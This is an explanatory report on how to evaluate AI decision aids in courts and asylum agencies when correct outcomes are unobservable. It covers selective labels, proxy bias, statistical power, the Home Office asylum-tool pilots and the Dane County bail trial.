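# Evaluating AI in public institutions when the right decision cannot be observed

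## Why the right answer to a public decision is often never seen

Courts, immigration authorities and welfare agencies decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, grant refugee protection, or pay or stop a benefit. Many of them now give their officials some form of artificial intelligence (AI), which here includes simple points formulas as well as large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text that can summarise and write documents. Evaluating such a tool means finding out whether decisions are better with it than without it. Ideally, an evaluator would count the mistakes made with and without the tool, but for many public decisions this is impossible because nobody ever learns the right answer.

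The most studied tools score risk. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula for American bail hearings, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Over 60 per cent of Americans live in places with such risk tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Other tools summarise and search. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has one that summarises asylum cases and one that searches policy and country information. The campaign group Open Rights Group (2026) reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that officials use them in every asylum decision. Tools can also do preparatory work, such as drafting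 documents or researching the law. The British government plans to give judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, AI assistants that analyse case material and look up law (Scottish Legal News, 2026, *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*).

A tool makes the decision itself if the institution acts on its output automatically. Judges in England and Wales have ruled this out for their own courts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News.

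### Three ways of deciding

An evaluation of any of these tools can compare three ways of deciding. In human-alone, an official decides without the tool. In human-with-AI, the official sees the tool's output and then decides. In AI-alone, the institution follows the output regardless of what an official thinks. Including AI-alone is worthwhile even where the law forbids deciding this way, because it helps show whether officials improve on the tool when they depart from it.

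Much of the published evidence on risk tools concerns how well their scores predict. In a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish a tool's accuracy from its performance against unaided judges and its effect on judges who receive its advice. They stress that the answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review that they cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Tools in that range provide real information, but a judge may already have that information or may use the score badly.

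There is evidence that an accurate tool can fail to improve decisions in several ways. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes; the caseworkers largely ignored the tool. When officials do follow a tool's advice, their decisions can get better or worse. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a tool that distinguished types of liver cancer correctly in most cases. Pathologists who used it became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and not all of them improved overall.

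The same checklist reports an experiment in which judges read invented case histories, some of which included an estimate of the defendant's likelihood of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones. Judges may behave differently with real defendants, but the experiment shows that a score's effect depends on how its reader uses it, which testing the score alone cannot measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts, and a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no gain in the accuracy of bail decisions.

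Summarising and drafting tools make it even harder to tell whether a decision was right. A checker can compare a summary with the original interview and count the errors, but even an accurate summary may lead an official to skip the passage that mattered most to the case. Evaluators therefore have to examine the decisions themselves, and they need some idea of what a correct decision is.

### What counts as a correct decision

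A decision is correct when the true facts warranted it under the standard the institution has to apply. For example, it is correct to refuse asylum if the applicant was not at risk, or to detain a defendant who would otherwise have fled or offended.

The outcome of a decision does not show whether it was correct in this sense. A defendant in jail cannot burgle houses, so judged by outcome every detention turns out well, even the detention of someone who would have waited for trial without offending. The result of a choice also typically depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which is outside the decision-maker's control, as Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how to assess decision-makers. A judge who releases a hundred people, each with a 5 per cent risk of offending, should expect about five of them to offend, and none of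 those cases necessarily shows bad judgement.

A decision can be lawful and well reasoned but still wrong. An official can follow the procedure, weigh every document, write careful reasons and still refuse a person who was in danger, because the only witness who could have confirmed the story was out of reach. A colleague might read the same claim carelessly, grant it and be right. Courts that review decisions rightly look mostly at law and reasoning, because officials can be responsible only for what they could have known at the time.

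Correctness is thus a harsh test of any single decision but a much fairer one for comparing two ways of deciding. If several thousand cases are randomly divided between officials who have a tool and officials who do not, bad luck will affect both groups about equally, so a large difference in their error rates must come from how they decided. This comparison requires observing the errors, which is difficult.

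### How the answer goes missing

In some cases the decision itself makes it impossible to observe the outcome. Once a judge detains a defendant, that person cannot miss court, so nobody can find out whether he would have appeared if released. Cash bail creates a similar problem. In Dane County, some defendants pay the sum and go free, but they may behave differently with money at stake, so their conduct does not show what they would have done if released on a signature.

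In other cases the fact exists and nobody checks it. When an agency decides a benefit claim, it is already a fact whether the claimant lived alone in March or earned less than the limit. An investigator with enough time could probably establish it, but agencies do not have that time for every claim. Asylum claims are harder to check. Whether a woman belonged to a banned party or spent a year in prison is also a past fact, but the proof may be in the files of the government she fled. Whether she would be in danger on return is a forecast. If the authority grants her protection, that forecast goes untested, as does a forecast of a detained defendant's conduct. If it refuses her and she goes back, officials could in principle find out what happened to her, but they do not ordinarily do so. Even if she stayed safe for several years, that would not prove the refusal correct, because refugee law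 asks whether there was a real risk, not whether harm was certain. An appeal produces another judgement on her claim, sometimes with new evidence, but does not establish whether the risk was real.

In other decisions, reasonable officials disagree about what is right. Suppose that two judges agree on every detail of a burglary and on the offender's record, but one would impose two years in prison and the other four. No missing fact or later event would settle the matter. If the offender commits another burglary, that is evidence about whether the sentence protected the public, but hardly about whether it was a just punishment for the original one. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label data for machine-learning models, notes that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach value judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. Judges can still disagree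 about those value judgements when the prediction is correct.

An institution might ask experts to write an answer key for such cases. Helzner considered this for a set of insurance claims but rejected it because it would have been costly and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. An evaluator can still find some errors when experts disagree about the right answer, because a criminal sentence above the legal maximum, or one based on somebody else's criminal record, is wrong on any view.

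The remedy depends on which of these obstacles is present. Funding investigators will uncover a fact that nobody has checked, but the only way to learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released is to release similar defendants. Neither remedy will settle a dispute about values. Many public decisions involve more than one of these obstacles, as the asylum case does.

### Two kinds of mistake

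Statisticians treat each person as having one possible outcome for every decision an official could take. A defendant, for example, has one outcome if released and another if detained. Only one of these occurs, and the hidden one, which would have occurred under the decision not taken, is called the counterfactual outcome.

Ben-Michael and colleagues build their definition of a mistake on what the person would do if released. They set it against the decision in a two-by-two table and attach a loss, or cost, to each cell:

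| | Official releases | Official detains |
|---|---|---|
| **Would cause no trouble if released** | Correct (loss 0) | Wrongly harsh (loss ℓ) |
| **Would offend or miss court if released** | Wrongly lenient (loss 1) | Correct (loss 0) |

In the bail studies, a wrongly harsh decision is a "false positive" and a wrongly lenient one is a "false negative". *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a paper on research that compares judges, calls these mistakes type-1 and type-2 errors. The table also fits other decisions if "release" becomes "grant the loan" or "pay the benefit".

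The symbol ℓ is the loss ratio: how bad a wrongly harsh decision is relative to a wrongly lenient one. The average loss of any way of deciding is then

average loss = share of wrongly lenient decisions + ℓ × share of wrongly harsh decisions.

Suppose that one court makes 100 wrongly lenient and 200 wrongly harsh decisions in 1,000 cases, while another court with similar defendants makes 140 and 120. Which court does better depends on the loss ratio ℓ, which is how bad a wrongly harsh decision is relative to a wrongly lenient one. If the two mistakes are equally bad (ℓ = 1), the weighted totals are 300 and 260, and the second court does better. If holding a harmless person is only a quarter as bad as releasing a dangerous one (ℓ = 0.25), the totals are 150 and 170, and the first court does better. The ranking changes at ℓ = 0.5. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape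 than for one innocent person to suffer corresponds to a loss ratio of ten. Somebody in the institution has to choose ℓ, because it is a value judgement that data cannot settle. People who claim that a tool "reduces errors" without stating ℓ have usually assumed that it is 1.

Wrongly approving someone and wrongly refusing them harm different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the example of a lender. A bad loan costs the lender money and shows up in its accounts, but refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant and leaves no record of the mistake. Bail decisions have the same imbalance. A crime by a released defendant may reach the newspapers, while the needless detention of a harmless defendant looks the same as a detention that prevented a crime. An institution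 that learns only from the mistakes it can see will tend to become harsher.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the table takes into account only what would happen after release. Some people would offend even if the judge imposed cash bail, for instance because they would pay it and go free. The table counts a harsh decision in these cases as correct, although it prevents nothing. Earlier work by some of the same researchers separates these people from those whom a harsh decision would have stopped, but this requires stronger assumptions.

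### What 700 releases reveal about 1,000 defendants

Researchers call data selectively labelled when a decision determines whether anyone records the outcome. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. A defendant's failure to return to court can appear in the records only if the judge let the defendant go.

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, release 700 and detain 300, and 140 of the 700 reoffend before trial. The reoffending rate among those released is 20 per cent. The rate if the judges had released everyone is unknown, because no one can observe what the 300 detained people would have done. If none of them would have reoffended, it would be 140 in 1,000, or 14 per cent. If all of them would have, it would be 440 in 1,000, or 44 per cent. These figures are the bounds, the lowest and highest values that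 the data allow. A larger sample with the same proportions would give the same bounds.

The range also applies to any comparison between the judges and a tool. D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to improve its decisions on very small loans. He could check the model when it refused loans that the loan officers had made, because the repayments were on record, but not when it approved loans that the officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

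The same thing happens if a tool agrees with the judges on all but 200 of the 1,000 defendants. In this example, the tool would detain 100 people the judges released, 40 of whom reoffended. The judges were wrongly lenient in those 40 cases and the tool would have been wrongly harsh in the other 60, so the tool would have made 20 more mistakes. It would also release 100 people the judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. If none of this second group would have reoffended, the judges made 100 mistakes and the tool would have made none. If all of them would have, the tool would have made 100 and the judges none. Counting all mistakes equally, following the tool would have led to between 80 fewer mistakes and 120 more across both groups. The tool would have made fewer mistakes overall only if fewer than 40 of the 100 people in the second group would have reoffended.

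### Why similar released people cannot fill the gap

One way to narrow the range is to assume that the detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as released defendants who resemble them on paper, with the same age, charge and record. If that rate is 30 per cent, 90 of the 300 detained people would have reoffended, and the overall rate would be 23 per cent. Of the 100 detained people whom the tool would release, 30 would reoffend, and the tool now seems to make 20 fewer mistakes than the judges.

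A judge who detained one of two people who look identical in the database had some reason to do so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts a tool receives from those only a person in the courtroom perceives, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. If judges read such signs well, the people they detained were more dangerous than their look-alikes, and assuming the two groups are alike makes the tool look better than it is. If the true rate among the 100 were 60 per cent instead of 30, following the tool would have produced 40 more mistakes than the judges made.

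But judges also react to things that predict little, and the review lists demeanour and fatigue among them. If fatigue explains why some defendants were detained and their look-alikes released, the look-alikes are a fair guide to the detained. If judges mistook harmless nervousness for guilt, the detained may even have been safer than their look-alikes. The records would be the same in all of these situations, so they can't be used to tell which one occurred.

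Even when judges know nothing beyond the file, they may always detain people with a certain kind of record, which leaves no similar released people whose outcomes could be used to estimate theirs. De-Arteaga (2018) argued that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail on selectively labelled data for reasons unrelated to hidden information. Recent statistical work still has to assume both problems away to get a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a precise result only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to how they would behave, and that every type of person has some chance of release. Where the judge may have seen more than the record contains, the result is again a range.

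Other researchers use differences between judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing many more people than others. Others accept the range and look for ways to shrink it. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a study of the worst outcomes that a selective record may conceal, includes a method for ranking extra outcomes by how much uncertainty they would remove for their cost. In bail cases, collecting those outcomes means releasing people whom judges would otherwise have detained.

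### Arrests that stand in for crimes, and goals that nobody measures

A court observes rearrest rather than reoffending, even for the people it releases, though the example has so far treated reoffending as observable for that group. Rearrest is a proxy measure, something countable used in place of the thing of interest, and it depends on the actions of the police as well as the defendant.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) examine what happens when arrests are used to measure offending. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because heavier policing produces the same number of arrests from fewer offences. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be rearrested, but if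 the prediction is used as a forecast of crime, it ranks the two people in the wrong order. In the researchers' simulations, adding neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of offending when neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour. They also analysed 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, using real rearrests but simulated offending, because no data set records offending. How much the distortion matters in a given place therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

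An evaluation that uses a distorted proxy is distorted in the same way. A judge who detained mainly people from heavily policed districts would score well when evaluated on rearrests, even if those people committed no more crime than anyone else. Missed court dates are a less distorted measure, because the court itself records who is absent, but they cover only part of what a bail judge has to decide.

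The remaining part is what economists call omitted payoffs, which are goals that the decision-maker pursues and the evaluator does not measure. Suppose that a study scores judges only on missed court dates. A judge detains a man because he has threatened a witness, although he would certainly have come to court, and releases a mother with a moderate risk of absence because nobody else can look after her children. Both decisions count against the judge, and a tool that optimises attendance will score better. The judge's lower score reflects the other goals she weighed against attendance, not a failure to predict it. Replacing her with the tool would drop those goals without anyone having decided to drop them.

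A judge who weighs goals that the evaluation leaves out is easily mistaken for one who predicts poorly, since both release people with high scores and detain people with low ones. Asking judges for their reasons helps somewhat, though people can come up with reasons after deciding. Measuring more outcomes also helps, and the PSA gives evaluators three to follow by scoring missed court, new crime and new violent crime separately. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. Any deterrent effect would be on people who never come before the court, and retribution does not aim at any later event that a clerk could record.

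## Time saved and decision quality: the Home Office asylum pilots

An institution can measure how long its decisions take even when it cannot observe whether they are correct. In 2024 the Home Office piloted its two asylum tools on real claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the time that officials saved in some detail and the quality of their decisions in a few sentences. The findings on quality have since become important, because when an MP asked in April 2026 how the department had validated its asylum tools, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered by describing the two pilots.

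### The tools and the tests

An official deciding an asylum claim works from the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to extract the main points of the transcript and write a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that answers officials' questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes and its answers to earlier requests for country information. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, so neither pilot could test AI alone. Each compared officials using the tool with officials working without it.

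The Home Office ran each pilot in two decision-making units, the regional offices that interview applicants and decide their claims. It used different units for the two tools and picked them because they were available. In each pilot, a test group had the tool and a comparison group worked without it. The Home Office asked both groups to log details of each case they handled.

| | Summaries | Policy search |
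|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Afterwards the Home Office surveyed the officials who had used the tools and interviewed 21 of them. In the search pilot, 39 of the 50 people in the test group replied to the survey, but in the summary pilot only 26 of 60 replied after the first phase and 6 of 45 after the second. The Home Office left those six replies out of its analysis.

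### What the minutes measure

Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes faster than those without. The Home Office reports this as a 32 per cent saving, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without summaries and 49 with them. The search tool saved officials about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while they wrote the decision.

This is decent evidence for government pilots. Both pilots had a comparison group, and officials logged individual cases instead of guessing the overall saving at the end. Their interview answers mostly fit the figures, although some thought the summaries saved little time because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. In the search pilot, the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, which makes it less likely that one group had easier cases. The Home Office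 reports no such check on the caseloads in the summary pilot.

The times are still self-reported, and people who know that a tool is supposed to save time may record shorter times when they use it. The logs may also be incomplete. In the summary pilot, they contain only about three cases per official for each eight-week phase. In the search pilot, officials without the tool logged about seven cases each and officials with it about five. That does not show that the tool slowed anyone down, because the logs were not designed to count output. The pilots measured minutes spent on particular tasks, not the number of claims decided.

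Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, and concludes that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. The Home Office's position, which Norris gave Parliament in another answer in April 2026, is that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth's argument is a little too strong, because someone returning to a case after several weeks may get through the transcript faster with a summary to orient them, and users in the pilot did describe the summaries as a refresher. However, careful reading of the transcript is also how officials would find a mistake in the summary. The Home Office did not report how much of each transcript officials read, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much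 from skipped pages.

### From similar scores to unchanged quality

To assess quality, Home Office staff reviewed a dip-sample (a small selection of files) from each group using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks. In both pilots, a similar proportion of the reviewed decisions were "sustained" with and without the tool, though the Home Office gives no percentages. It took this similarity to suggest that the tools had neither improved nor damaged decision quality.

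That inference needs several premises, which the Home Office does not spell out:

- The files that staff reviewed give a fair picture of each group's decisions.
- The two groups would have decided equally well if neither had used the tool.
- Officials in the pilot received the same kind of output that they would receive in everyday use.
- A Calibre review can tell better decisions from worse ones.
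- If there had been a difference that mattered, the review would have shown it.

The Home Office does not say how many files were in the dip-sample, how staff chose them or whether the reviewers knew which group a file came from. Its target for routine checks used to be 3.5 per cent of decisions and is now 2 per cent. Even at the higher rate, reviewers would have checked only three of the 95 comparison cases in the summary pilot. They probably checked more than that, but the published account is consistent with a sample of either 20 or 200. Further details may be hard to get, because the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information a complainant had requested about the evaluation.

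It is also unclear whether the two groups were alike. The Home Office acknowledges that choosing units by availability makes it risky to generalise to other units, but it does not explain how individual officials ended up with or without the tool, which affects the comparison within the pilot. If the test group consisted of volunteers, for instance, they may have been more confident or more experienced than their colleagues. Experience varies a great deal in these units. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, found that decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. In a comparison group of 15 people, three or four recent recruits could shift the pass rate noticeably. Assigning officials to the groups by lottery would have dealt with most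 of this problem. Failing that, the Home Office could have compared each group's scores with the same group's scores from before the pilot, but it reports no earlier scores.

The summaries that officials used were better than those they would receive without a filter. Technical specialists, experienced staff who advise decision-makers and check their work, read every summary first and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials then decided those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it means the pilot tested the summariser combined with expert checking. It also took cases out of the test group without taking similar ones out of the comparison group. If long or confused interviews are harder to summarise, the remaining test cases were easier than average, which would inflate both the time saved and the quality score.

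A rough calculation shows how much this could hide. Suppose that 55 per cent of decisions would pass a quality review without the tool. If officials had used the 9 per cent of summaries that were faulty, and every decision made with one had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by 9 per cent of 55, or about five percentage points. That is the worst case at the pilot's failure rate, because an official who reads the transcript will catch some of the errors. Summaries may fail more often in everyday use. After the rollout, Home Office specialists failed 22 per cent of a sample of 203 summaries, Illingworth reports.

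Reviewers attributed none of the failed decisions in the summary pilot to the tool. But a reviewer who sees that an official overlooked part of an applicant's story can't easily tell whether the official missed it in the transcript or never looked because the summary left it out. The Home Office also asked officials whether the tools had influenced them, and none of those interviewed about the summaries thought so. People are poor judges of this, though. The pathologists who became less accurate when their diagnostic tool was wrong presumably didn't notice its effect on them.

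### How large a difference could the pilots have detected?

Suppose, generously, that staff reviewed every logged case, that the groups were alike and that the scores were sound. Similar pass rates would still show that quality was unchanged only if the pilots were large enough to reveal a change. The chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its statistical power. Researchers usually say that they have detected a difference when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time, and they usually aim for 80 per cent power. With those conventions, the smallest difference in pass rates that a study can reliably detect is roughly

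2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the pass rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 per cent threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 per cent power.

The Home Office did not publish a pass rate for the pilots, but about 55 per cent is a reasonable guess, since a little over half of asylum decisions met the department's quality standard at around that time. At that rate, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 16 percentage points for the summary pilot, which had 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, and about 13 for the search pilot, which had 270 and 214. If the summaries had cut the pass rate from 55 to 39 per cent, a review of every case would have had about a four in five chance of detecting the fall. It would have missed a fall of 11 points about half the time and a fall of five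 points about six times in seven.

These figures are optimistic. A dip-sample covers only some of the cases, and with 50 reviewed files in each group the smallest detectable difference grows to about 28 points. The formula also treats every case as independent, but cases decided by the same official tend to share that official's strengths and weaknesses. In the summary pilot's comparison group, at most 30 people decided the 95 cases.

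The Home Office does not define "sustained". The estimate of 55 per cent assumes that it means meeting the department's standard. It could instead mean that the outcome was probably right even if the reasoning was flawed, and the department's reviewers accept about 94 per cent of decisions on that test. The detectable difference in the summary pilot would then shrink to about ten points, but a fall from 94 to 84 per cent would mean nearly three times as many wrong outcomes. The pilot would miss even a doubling of wrong outcomes, from 6 to 12 per cent, at least half the time.

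### Showing that a tool is no worse

The pilots could have used a more suitable test. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. A very small study will almost never reject it. Treating "no significant difference" as reassurance therefore rewards small studies, because the tool will appear safer when staff review fewer files.

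A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the old one, and so worth adopting if it works about as well. They decide in advance how much worse the new treatment can be and still be acceptable, a limit called the margin. Then they run the trial and calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. They accept the new treatment only if the unfavourable end of that range lies within the margin. A small study produces a wide range, so it can fail the test even if the two treatments did equally well.

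The Home Office needed the summaries only to save time without making decisions worse. Suppose it had allowed the pass rate to fall by at most five points, and exactly 55 per cent of decisions had passed in both groups. Even with every logged case reviewed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would have run from about 11 points worse to 11 points better for the summary tool, and from nine points worse to nine better for the search tool. Both tools would have failed because the data could not rule out a fall of more than five points.

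If a tool made no difference to decision quality, it would need about 1,550 reviewed cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing a test with a five-point margin. That is a lot of reviewing, but the total is close to the 3,040 decisions covered by the Home Office's routine checks in the year to October 2025, in the teams that the borders inspectorate examined. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases. Whoever chooses the margin has to judge, in part, how much harm to applicants and the public the saved time can justify. In a system that makes 50,000 decisions a year, a five-point rise in the share of substandard decisions would mean 2,500 more of them.

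### What a Calibre score records

All of this assumes the quality score measures quality. Calibre sorts each reviewed decision into one of five bands, according to the errors the reviewer finds. A minor error would not affect the outcome, a significant error weakens the reasoning enough to need attention, and a critical or "fail" error may make the outcome unreliable. Tuckett gives the scale and the number of decisions placed in each band by routine checks between November 2024 and October 2025.

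| Score | What the reviewer found | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20 per cent minor errors | 39% |
| QS2 | 20 per cent or more minor errors | 15% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding, security or modern slavery | 6% |

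The Home Office treats QS1 and QS2 as satisfactory and wants at least 75 per cent of decisions to be rated one or the other. None of the main decision-making units was meeting that target when the inspectors visited.

A reviewer works from the same file as the official and has no better way of knowing whether the applicant would be in danger, so the score mostly measures how well the official handled the evidence. This is useful because a bad summary might lead an official to read a transcript carelessly. But QS5 is the only band that indicates a doubtful outcome, and it also includes decisions that broke a safeguarding rule but may have been right. The score does not separate wrongly harsh decisions from wrongly lenient ones, so two groups that made opposite mistakes could have identical scores. The Home Office compared outcomes between the groups and found no significant difference for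 the most common nationality in the summary pilot, and similar outcomes across nationalities in the search pilot. These comparisons offer some protection against missing opposite mistakes, but they involve even fewer cases.

The scores are also unreliable as records. The inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own analysis for the same period gave 62 per cent. The inspectors could not reconcile the two. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to the British asylum process, cites a third count, by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. It found significant or fail errors in 42 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025, which leaves 58 per cent without them. An internal Home Office report in July 2025 attributed problems in the data to the move from one version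 of Calibre to another. The eight-point gap between the inspectors' figure and the department's is larger than the five-point margin in the example above.

Changes to the labels have also made the published figures harder to compare. The Home Office used to publish a single percentage for decision quality, which was 52 per cent for 2023/24. In February 2026 Norris told Parliament that the next year's figures were late because the department was reviewing its methodology and thresholds. When it resumed publication, it gave figures for all five bands, which is more informative, but it described everything from QS1 to QS4 as "correct", which left only 6 per cent of decisions as incorrect. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a newsletter post about the change, calls this "unrealistically generous" given how many refusals are overturned on appeal. A pilot could therefore report that 54 or 94 per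 cent of the same decisions were good, depending on its threshold.

### Can the reviewers agree?

Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who score decisions. Tuckett found that only 38 per cent of these checks (98 of 258) were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, up from 28 per cent the year before, and some units were not doing the checks at all. An unsatisfactory check does not necessarily mean that the specialist passed a bad decision or failed a good one. In 55 per cent of the checks, the senior caseworker found significant or fail errors but still considered the outcome correct. Even so, this is a poor record for the specialists, whose judgement the pilots relied on.

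Unreliable scoring tends to make two groups look more alike than they are. Call s the chance that a reviewer passes a good decision and t the chance that a reviewer fails a bad one. If reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in both groups, then

observed difference in pass rates = (s + t − 1) × true difference.

With perfect reviewers, both chances are 1 and the observed difference is the true one. If reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time on good and bad decisions alike, the multiplier is 0.6, and a real gap of 16 points will appear as less than 10. If they are right only half the time, the gap vanishes. A harmless tool would therefore produce similar scores, but so would a harmful one scored by careless reviewers. Nobody has published values of s and t for Calibre, and finding them would require comparing the scores with a better judgement of the same cases. One approach is to have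 a second official decide each case without seeing the first decision.

One internal exercise suggests that routine scoring may miss many poorly evidenced decisions. In August and September 2025 the department's Chief Casework Team examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 did not have enough evidence to support a decision. The inspectors call the exercise limited and say that those 37 decisions were likely to be incorrect. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a person whose file is thin may still be a refugee. But the 37 decisions were 79 per cent of the sample, while only 6 per cent of decisions fell into QS5 in routine checks, and the choice of cases is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

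### How much the Home Office claimed

The Home Office was open about many of these limits. It said that the pilots were small and their findings could only indicate what a full rollout might look like. It also warned that its units were not representative and that self-reporting could introduce errors. It chose to publish the 9 per cent figure, though it could have left out summaries that no official ever used. It said that it had too few cases to test fully whether outcomes varied between groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment. According to Norris, the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce, which advises departments on evaluation, had reviewed and agreed the methods.

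Given those caveats, the pilots were a reasonable first step. They could show whether the tools worked at all, whether officials would use them and whether they saved appreciable time. Early pilots often have to be small, and giving unfiltered summaries to thousands of officials to get a larger sample would have been unwise.

The Home Office states its finding on decision quality more firmly at the end of its evaluation than at the start. It first says that the tools "did not appear to impact negatively or positively on decision quality". In the conclusion, it says that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality", although both statements rest on the same dip-sample. A more accurate conclusion would have been that the pilots found no sign of harm but could not have ruled out a large amount of it. The summary tool went into operational use in April 2026, a week after Norris told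 Parliament that the pilots had validated it.

### Time and quality in other government trials

The same limitation appears outside asylum casework. In 2025 the Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for British departments, reported on a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word and Outlook. About 20,000 civil servants used it for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had a far larger sample than the asylum pilots, but its evidence on time was weaker because it relied on users' own estimates of their overall saving. The trial did not score the work that users produced.

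The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of the same assistant, Copilot. It asked staff how much time they had saved, and also had people carry out set tasks with and without Copilot and compared the results. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users. They were slower at analysing data in Excel, and their analysis was less accurate. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, which a measure of time alone would have missed. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Set tasks like these are easier to assess than asylum decisions, because evaluators can decide beforehand what a good answer contains.

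## Randomising which cases get the AI: the Dane County bail trial

The Home Office compared groups of officials who may have differed from the start, and it relied on reviewers to judge whether their decisions were good. A bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided both problems. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a method like a coin flip decided whether the court saw a defendant's risk score, and researchers then recorded what the defendant did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

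### What the judge saw

After an arrest in Dane County, a court official holds a short first hearing. The county calls this official a commissioner, but most researchers say "judge". The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out of jail. The judge always has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes add details about the defendant's job, family or record.

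The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, both from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It does not use race or gender. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation, taking local law and resources into account. In the version that Imai and colleagues describe, it recommended a signature bond if both scores were 4 or lower and there was no flag, large cash bail if there was a flag or either score was 6, and small cash bail otherwise. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

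Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the number, so the last digit was effectively random.

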